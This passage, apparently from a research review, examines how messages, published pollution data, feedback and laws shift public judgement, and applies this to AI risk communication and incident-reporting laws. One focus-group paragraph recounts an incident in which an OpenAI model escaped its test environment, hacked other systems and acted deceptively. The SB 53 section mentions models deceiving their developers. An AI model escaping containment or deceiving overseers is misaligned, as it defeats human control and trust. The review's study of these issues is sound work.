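The less contagious disease had an $R_0$ of 3, meaning that one patient would infect three people if nobody were immune. An unvaccinated person's chance of catching it is 43 per cent if 42 per cent of people are vaccinated, 12 per cent if 62 per cent are, and zero if two-thirds are. The vaccine had side effects as bad as the disease in 30 per cent of cases. A purely selfish person should therefore get vaccinated when uptake is 42 per cent and refuse when it is 62 per cent, although everyone would be better off if a few more people accepted.

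Participants free-rode only a little. Their average intention to get vaccinated, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 60.3 when uptake was low and 54.6 when it was high. Explaining herd immunity raised average intention from 53.0 to 58.6. The whole gain came from the western countries (the United States, Germany and the Netherlands), where intention rose from 45.0 to 56.6. In South Korea, Vietnam and Hong Kong it stayed at about 61. For the more contagious disease, which infected most unvaccinated people whatever the uptake, the explanation made almost no difference, because most people wanted the vaccine anyway.

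The effect also depended on what the explanation emphasised. When uptake was high, a short text raised intentions to vaccinate by 6.7 points if it ended by saying that vaccination protects others, and by 1.2 points if it ended by saying that others' vaccinations protect you. When uptake was low, the first version raised intentions by 0.6 points and the second by 6.4. An interactive simulation of the disease spreading through two populations raised intentions by 8.7 points on average, regardless of which point came last or how high uptake was. But people spent about two minutes on the simulation and 30 seconds on the text, so the extra time may explain the simulation's larger effect.

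These gains are in judgement and intention only. The diseases were fictional, the side effects were far more common than those of real vaccines, and participants were 29 years old on average. In *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, Ervas and colleagues found that comparing people to bees in a hive made a message about collective immunity more convincing but did not make them more willing to get vaccinated. Böhm, Meier and colleagues (2019) report that people are more willing to get vaccinated when it protects others "who have low responsibility for not being vaccinated", such as people too ill to have the vaccine.

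Jillian Jordan, Erez Yoeli and David Rand ran a series of American experiments comparing appeals to protect others with appeals to protect oneself from COVID-19, through precautions such as handwashing and staying at home. In mid-March 2020, messages about protecting the public raised people's intentions to take precautions more than messages about protecting oneself. By late April the two worked equally well. In December the team invited 152,556 newsletter subscribers to sign up for a contact-tracing app, and a message that combined the two appeals may have worked better than either alone.

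In early 2021, Daniel Freeman and colleagues gave 18,855 British adults one of ten texts about vaccination. None of the texts changed the views of people who were willing or doubtful. Among the strongly hesitant, a text about the vaccine's benefits to the reader lowered hesitancy by 1.5 points on a scale from 7 to 35, significantly more than texts about protecting others did. Perhaps people who reject a vaccine mostly distrust it, and an appeal to others' welfare does not address that distrust.

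Feeling close to other people could even make the risk seem smaller. In 2021 Williams, Rauwolf and colleagues asked 153 volunteers, mostly British, to judge imagined encounters such as exercising in a gym (*Closing the Gap*, 2024). For the riskiest encounters, they rated the danger at 5.6 out of 7 with friends or family and 6.0 with strangers, and they were nearly a full point more willing to take the risk with people they knew. Concrete information about how the virus spreads then reduced their willingness. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result suggests a difficulty for campaigns that try to make a risk feel closer, because the people most likely to infect someone are often those that person feels safest with.

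### Air quality readings from embassy roofs

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor and began tweeting hourly readings of PM2.5, particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. People could see the smog, but few had reliable figures for how dangerous it was. The State Department later extended the scheme to other cities.

Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *U.S. Embassy Air-Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, studied whether the readings affected air quality. Because the monitors had no data from before their installation, they used satellite estimates going back to 1998. They compared 50 cities that received monitors with others among 466 cities in 136 countries, before and after each installation. The monitors led to a fall in PM2.5 of 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre, which is substantial given that the World Health Organization recommends a yearly average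 of no more than 5. Jha and La Nauze valued the lives saved at 127 million dollars a year for the median city.

Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that local Google searches for terms such as "air quality" rose after an embassy began tweeting its readings, so residents had apparently noticed. It also reports that the extra pay American diplomats receive for working in unpleasant places fell, in line with the satellite data. La Nauze suggests that the readings may have helped officials who wanted stricter policies, prompted residents to campaign, or been accompanied by quiet pressure from Washington. Residents may also have trusted a foreign government that had no reason to make the local one look good.

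This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The State Department chose where to put its monitors, and it may have chosen cities where governments were already under pressure over pollution. These causes are hard to separate in China, where five cities had American monitors by 2013 but there were also almost two weeks of extreme smog that January. *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* records that the government then expanded its own monitoring and that sales of masks and air cleaners rose sharply. People would have noticed that smog without instruments, though the monitors helped them see how bad it was.

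In a randomised experiment in China, Mark Buntaine and colleagues arranged for citizens to complain about firms that broke pollution limits, either privately to regulators or publicly on social media. Public complaints cut firms' violations by 60 per cent and the concentration of sulphur dioxide in their emissions by 12 per cent, according to *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025). The researchers concluded that regulators acted because they wanted to avoid public unrest. If so, published pollution figures reduce pollution by making officials fear unrest, and a government that does not mind complaints could ignore the figures.

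*Empowering Environmental Governance* also describes a cheaper substitute for embassy monitors. Its team sent daily alerts based on satellite data to influential users of X in five cities, including Kolkata and Kigali. People saw the alerts about 70,000 times in a month, which is not much for cities of that size, and the team has not yet measured any effect on air quality. The paper also notes earlier findings that monitoring helps mainly when the people who receive the information have a reason to act on it and the power to do so.

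In March 2025 the US government suspended public access to the embassy readings. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a journal then withdrew its acceptance of their study of air pollution in five Indian cities because nobody could check the raw data. The suspension may also provide the best test yet of Jha and La Nauze's result. If the readings kept pollution down, pollution should rise in the cities that lost them compared with similar cities, and satellites can still measure whether it does.

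### Smoke and the people who work in it

Second-hand smoke became harder to dismiss when it was described as a hazard at work. Customers who disliked it could choose another bar, but a waitress could not avoid it and breathed it for years. The new description focused on a large risk to a particular group, to whom employers already had legal duties, instead of a small risk to everyone. It also drew attention to individual victims. Norma Broin, an American flight attendant who had never smoked, developed lung cancer and led a class action that tobacco companies settled in 1997 by agreeing to fund a 300-million-dollar research foundation. In Canada, Heather Crowe, a waitress who had also never smoked, appeared in government advertisements while she was dying of lung cancer.

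Surveys from New Zealand, which made bars and restaurants smoke-free in December 2004, suggest how much the framing mattered. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* reports that 56 per cent of adults supported smoke-free bars the month before. In a separate survey that year, 81 per cent said that bar workers had a right to a smoke-free workplace, which requires smoke-free bars. Some of the 25-point difference must come from the wording, because people agree to a right more readily than to a ban. But many people who had doubts about the rule still accepted the reason for it.

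Support rose further once the law took effect. By April 2005 support for smoke-free bars had reached 69 per cent, and among smokers it had risen from 22 to 42 per cent. Support had been growing since 2001, so the law cannot have caused all of the increase, but overall support rose 13 points in five months, much faster than the earlier trend.

According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, 41.5 per cent of smokers wanted workplaces to be entirely smoke-free before the law, 54.3 per cent a year after it and 68.5 per cent after five years. Among non-smokers, the figures were 52.9, 62.1 and 73.4 per cent. Quitting probably did not cause the rise among smokers, because those who most favoured restrictions were presumably also the most likely to quit, which would have lowered support among those who still smoked.

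The likely reason is that people found out what smoke-free bars were like. Before the law, they had to imagine them, and they heard predictions that businesses would close. People also come to see a rule they live with as normal, just as they get used to unusual weather, as described in earlier sections. This tendency favours rules already in place.

Support for smoking rules does not always grow after they take effect. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* reviewed 12 studies of places such as campuses, hospital grounds and playgrounds. Support rose significantly in six and did not change significantly in the other six. Two studies found an early drop followed by a recovery, and none found a lasting fall. Only one study compared its site with a similar one that had no new rule, so a general shift in attitudes to smoking could account for part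 of the rise.

### How the four routes compare

| Route | Change in judgement | Change in behaviour | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the public | Small gains in intention, which depend on the message and the audience | None from posters in surgeries | Large randomised experiments, but few measure what people do |
| Feedback to those who decide | Rarely measured | 3.3% fewer antibiotics in England, none detected in Switzerland | National randomised trials with real prescriptions |
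| Published measurement | More searches about air quality | 2 to 4 micrograms less PM2.5 | One large comparison of cities, plus a related randomised trial |
| Rules | Often 10 to 20 points more support | Immediate where people obey | Before-and-after surveys, mostly without a comparison group |

The evidence for feedback is the strongest because researchers chose the recipients at random and counted what they did afterwards. But feedback only works when there is a count of each person's contribution, colleagues to compare them with, and someone whose opinion they care about. A few thousand GPs meet those conditions, and a few large AI companies might too, if a regulator had a measure of harm that covered all of them and that they accepted as fair. The public does not, because no one counts how much each citizen adds to a shared harm.

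The routes also work in different ways. Messages are meant to correct people's misjudgement of a harm. Feedback, and published figures that embarrass an official, give people a personal reason to act on a harm they may already have judged correctly, and a law removes the choice. People can free-ride even when everyone has the facts, so it is not surprising that the messages did least. Betsch's simulation did raise intentions, but participants never had to go to a clinic.

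Laws appear to change judgements the most, but the evidence on their effects is also the most biased. Researchers can survey people before and after a law only where one passed, and legislatures tend to pass laws when public opinion is already moving in favour of them. In New Zealand, a majority supported smoke-free bars before the law took effect. The surveys therefore show that a rule with fairly broad support can gain more, including among people it inconveniences, but they offer little evidence about rules that most people oppose.

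## What has been tried on judgements about AI

Most experiments on how people judge AI's risks have tested messages to the public, the approach that had the least effect in public health. The messages usually changed what people said they believed about AI, at least for a few minutes. They had less effect on support for policies, and in a large trial that offered people petitions on AI, a gloomy message did not make them more willing to sign. Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents or undergo audits, but these laws are designed for sudden disasters and do not cover gradual harm.

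### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics worry that warnings of extinction from AI draw attention away from harm it already does, such as spreading bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about AI's present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper style so that they would differ only in content.

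The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or 6 to 7 per cent of the range. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The second experiment, with 3,000 participants, gave the critics some support. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

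Hoes and Gilardi showed that worry about one AI risk does not reduce worry about another. But participants rated each risk separately and could call all of them serious, so the study measured concern rather than priority. Legislators, by contrast, cannot spend the same hour on two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open how extinction narratives affect funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention.

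Longer texts have larger effects on some beliefs. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles on AI's catastrophic dangers. Afterwards the readers saw AI's impact on society as less positive and had less faith in safety testing. The data on AI's impact were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, although the articles dealt with dangers of that kind. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, and it made little difference whether these described AI in human terms ("how they think").

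In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event included a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation that covered counterarguments, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

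Participants chose one of seven ranges in each survey. Their average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both surveys chose the same range twice. The rise in the median from 50 to 70 per cent overstates the change, because the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40 to 60 and 60 to 80 per cent.

There was also no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend, and 93 per cent of respondents agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Perhaps the experts had heard the arguments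 before, while newcomers were hearing the best case for the first time, but ten experts are too few to tell.

### More demand for policy, no more signatures

The best test of whether a message leads to action is *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

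In the control group, which read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Participants could then choose one of three petitions to sign on the petition website Change.org, or decline to sign. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on this choice. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about three points less willing to sign anything.

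Even people's stated willingness to sign is a poor guide to whether they will. About 43 per cent of participants said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent of the sample, or one in 14 of those who had said yes, did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey. A survey that asked only about intentions would have overstated the public's readiness to act.

Two months later, Battiston and colleagues asked 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups. This is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared. With roughly 750 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about seven points or more, as large as the original effect. If half of the gain had survived, the chance of detecting it would have been about one in four.

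Two trials registered in 2026 use outcomes that are harder to satisfy by simply expressing approval. According to its registration, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* measures support for regulating AI after people watch a video, and whether they sign up for training. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, participants divide 100 dollars among four organisations that address different economic and social consequences. Dividing money shows people's priorities more directly than a rating does, because giving more to one organisation leaves less for the others.

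### The case against talking about extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that messages about AI should not lead with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very fast AI progress seem unrealistic. They also engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to messages about AI.

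The existing experiments fit the first reason badly. If reminders of death made people dismiss a message, the catastrophe headlines should not have raised ratings of catastrophe, and some newcomers at Harvard should have lowered their estimates. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants were taking a survey, and the Harvard audience had come by choice. People who dread the subject can scroll past it at home, and these studies could not detect that.

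Most opponents do not cite fear either, though they may not admit to it. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26 per cent of Americans disagreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The most common reason, which 36 per cent of them mentioned, was that other problems mattered more.

No AI experiment covered here tests the second reason, though people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is well established. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years and 1,024-fold in five. Someone who sees the first doubling and extends it in a straight line expects fivefold growth in two years and elevenfold in five. Researchers could show the curve to half the participants in a trial and check whether their forecasts improve. Correcting the bias would not settle how worried people should be, because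 a correct forecast of what AI can do does not show how much harm it will do.

The evidence on personal relevance is mixed. In a 2022 study summarised in the University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing*, readers found a story about AI's effect on "economies everywhere" more personally relevant than one about "your income". *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) links saying "we" rather than "I" to a greater perceived threat from AI, and proposes that "we" broadens the scope of what people consider. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found that hands-on use of generative AI improved the view that 1,041 British adults of working age had of the technology and did not raise their perceived personal risk, though they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

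Of the work covered here, only focus groups have tested a message close to epistemic degradation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which groups of conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about AI. The claim that AI is "making people dumber" did not resonate because AI users did not think it was happening to them, though they did worry about children. Psychologists find the same comparative optimism with other risks, and it fits the view that people need to feel personally at risk from a danger to take it seriously.

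But the same sessions suggest that people may discount AI risks more for lack of evidence than for lack of personal relevance. The first-round script included warnings of catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals more than conservatives. The second round replaced these with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Second-round participants found catastrophe plausible, though the incident had not happened to any of them, whereas first-round participants had treated it as conjecture. The incident may not fully explain this difference, because there was no control group and the second script also changed in other ways, including openly acknowledging that the subject sounded like science fiction.

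Trippenbach and colleagues' test supports their conclusion more than it supports their explanation. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. The test measured only relative appeal, so a message could come last and still raise support. People also predict their own reactions badly. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent, directive ones worked better in a test on 350,000 people.

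Randomised trials avoid that problem, and extinction also came last in one of them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Extinction scored 14 out of 100. The trial again measured stated willingness, which was about 14 times as common as signing in Battiston's trial.

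So messages about extinction can change beliefs and still be a poor way to recruit people. They may also be unnecessary for winning support for regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found that mandatory safety standards beat every alternative and that the option of no regulation always lost. Engagious found that participants backed its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Because support is already so broad, a message that raises it by a few more points changes little, and people still do not treat regulation as a priority.

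### Laws that turn harm into events

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over particular harms, such as the suicides of teenagers who used chatbots, will lead to audits, safety tests and liability rules that also guard against larger dangers. They think legislators will not act against powerful interests until the public cares enough. Yet California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models even though almost no voters rank AI as their top issue. The laws' requirements are modest, which may be why they could pass without a mass movement.

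California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

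Reporting rules let officials count harms. The law defines a type of event, dates each one from when the company discovers it, and requires the company to report it to a single office by a deadline. After a few years, officials can tell whether incidents are becoming more common, which they could not learn from personal experience. England's Chief Medical Officer likewise needed counts of prescriptions to tell GPs that they prescribed more antibiotics than their peers.

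Incident counts are harder to interpret than prescriptions, because a company reports only what it finds. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and detects 80 per cent of them, while another has 20 and detects 20 per cent. The first reports eight and the second four, so the more careful company looks twice as dangerous. Independent auditors could help by checking how thoroughly each company looks for incidents. The California office will publish only anonymous, combined figures, which protects companies that report honestly but prevents customers from comparing them.

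Gradual harm does not trigger a report under SB 53. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model or loss of control over one, if it leads to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. If 600 million people each lost 2 dollars, the total would pass a billion, but the losses would be spread across separate conversations rather than caused by one incident.

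A slow decline in people's ability to check a claim also has no moment of discovery from which the 15 days could run, because it starts on no particular day and a company would see only its own small part of it. Audits do not fill this gap if auditors check whether a company follows a framework that covers only catastrophes.

Where no reportable event occurs naturally, a legislature could define one. It might require developers to test their chatbots every quarter on 1,000 factual questions that an outside body keeps secret, and to file a report if the share of wrong answers rises from, say, 5 to 8 per cent. That threshold would be arbitrary, like the thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars. The test would measure the chatbots' accuracy, not the public's knowledge, so it could complement an annual test of ordinary people but not replace one.

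### Which remedy fits which mechanism

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future. For some parents, the letter was written as if by their own future child. The letters raised empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. Because a remedy can change the feeling it targets without changing support or behaviour, the table separates the remedies each explanation for neglect implies from those that have worked.

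| Mechanism | Remedy it implies | Best evidence from climate or health | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy for named victims | Tell one person's story | Little. Campaigns against second-hand smoke used named victims, but without a controlled test | Yes. Stories about individuals raised concern by 0.06 more than statistics did |
| Insensitivity to numbers | Compare harms side by side, or ask about one victim and then all | None. The evidence comes from charity appeals | No |
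| Psychological distance | Make the risk feel close | Belief in climate change rose 2.3%, but future letters did not move donations | Partly. Ashkinaze and colleagues used AI to write the stories, but about satellites and science funding |
| No visible victim | Publish measurements | Embassy monitors cut fine-particle pollution by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre | No. The new laws count only sudden harms |
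| Free-riding by citizens | Show that joint action works and is rewarding | A climate quiz raised public-awareness scores by 10 points | Not directly. A pessimistic message did not increase willingness to sign petitions |
| Harm that falls outside the firm | Rules, liability, or comparison with peers | Letters to GPs cut antibiotic prescribing by 3.3% | Laws exist, but without a controlled test |

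Most experiments on AI fall in the rows about feelings, where the evidence from other fields is weakest. In health, the remedies with measured effects on behaviour act on doctors, firms and officials, and researchers have hardly tried these on AI. One reason is that a researcher can recruit 3,000 people for a survey in an afternoon, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies, and nobody can randomly assign a law to half of them. Far more companies use AI than develop it, so a trial could send some of them a comparison of their safeguards with their competitors'.

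### Alarm and accuracy

Most of these studies ask whether concern rose, and none asks whether it rose to the right level. In the terms of the discount ratio, where $B$ is the benchmark weight and $W$ the actual one, a message improves a person's judgement by

$$|W_{\text{before}} - B| - |W_{\text{after}} - B|$$

Suppose the benchmark is 100 and a vivid story adds 70 to everybody's weight. Someone who started at 10 ends at 80, so their error falls from 90 to 20. Someone who started at 80 ends at 150, so their error rises from 20 to 50. If an experiment reports only the average rise in weight, both changes look like successes.

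Advice to campaigners often favours whatever raises concern most. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. Such stories will give AI more weight as an issue by making people overestimate how often the harms occur. The nerve-agent story in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* showed that the victim need not be real. The exaggeration applies to the harm in the story, which is usually a concentrated one, and does not change the weight people give to diffuse harms. So campaigners can't usually defend it by arguing that diffuse harms start so far below the benchmark that exaggeration only brings people closer to it.

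Alarm about AI can also lead people to false beliefs. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) describes experiments in which people who read about AI as more autonomous believed more conspiracy theories about it. In most cases, a greater sense of threat to society explained the link.

For the largest risks, however, there is no agreement on $B$. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tries to explain why experts' views of AI risk diverge so widely, and warns that both scepticism and undue alarm could do harm. The Harvard audience's median was 70 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. No one can score either answer for accuracy, and the audience's was not necessarily wrong, because AI had advanced a great deal since 2023 and the question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

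Researchers could still measure accuracy on questions that do have answers. Battiston and colleagues did this on a small scale, offering participants half a dollar or half a euro for a correct answer to a question chosen at random. Only 24 per cent of the control group knew that chatbots work by prediction, fewer than the third who would have been right by guessing among the three options. Similar questions could cover harm, such as how many incidents developers reported to California last year. An informative message should then lower the guesses of people who had overestimated the number and raise those of people who had underestimated it, whereas a merely alarming message would raise everybody's.

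Another test would compare equally vivid messages about two harms, one well documented and one that the evidence does not support. If concern rises by eight points for the first and by one for the second, readers are responding to the evidence. If it rises by eight for both, they are responding to the vivid writing, and the same technique would raise concern about an imaginary danger. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which harm the evidence did not support.

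A third measure is the accuracy of people's forecasts. Participants could estimate the chance that particular AI-related events will happen within a year, and researchers could score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so that lower scores are better. If 20 of 100 such events happen, someone who says 20 per cent each time averages 0.16, while someone who raises their estimate to 70 per cent after a frightening talk averages 0.41. The scores would show whether a message had made people better judges of AI or only more frightened of it, although accuracy on events a year away would not prove anyone right about extinction.
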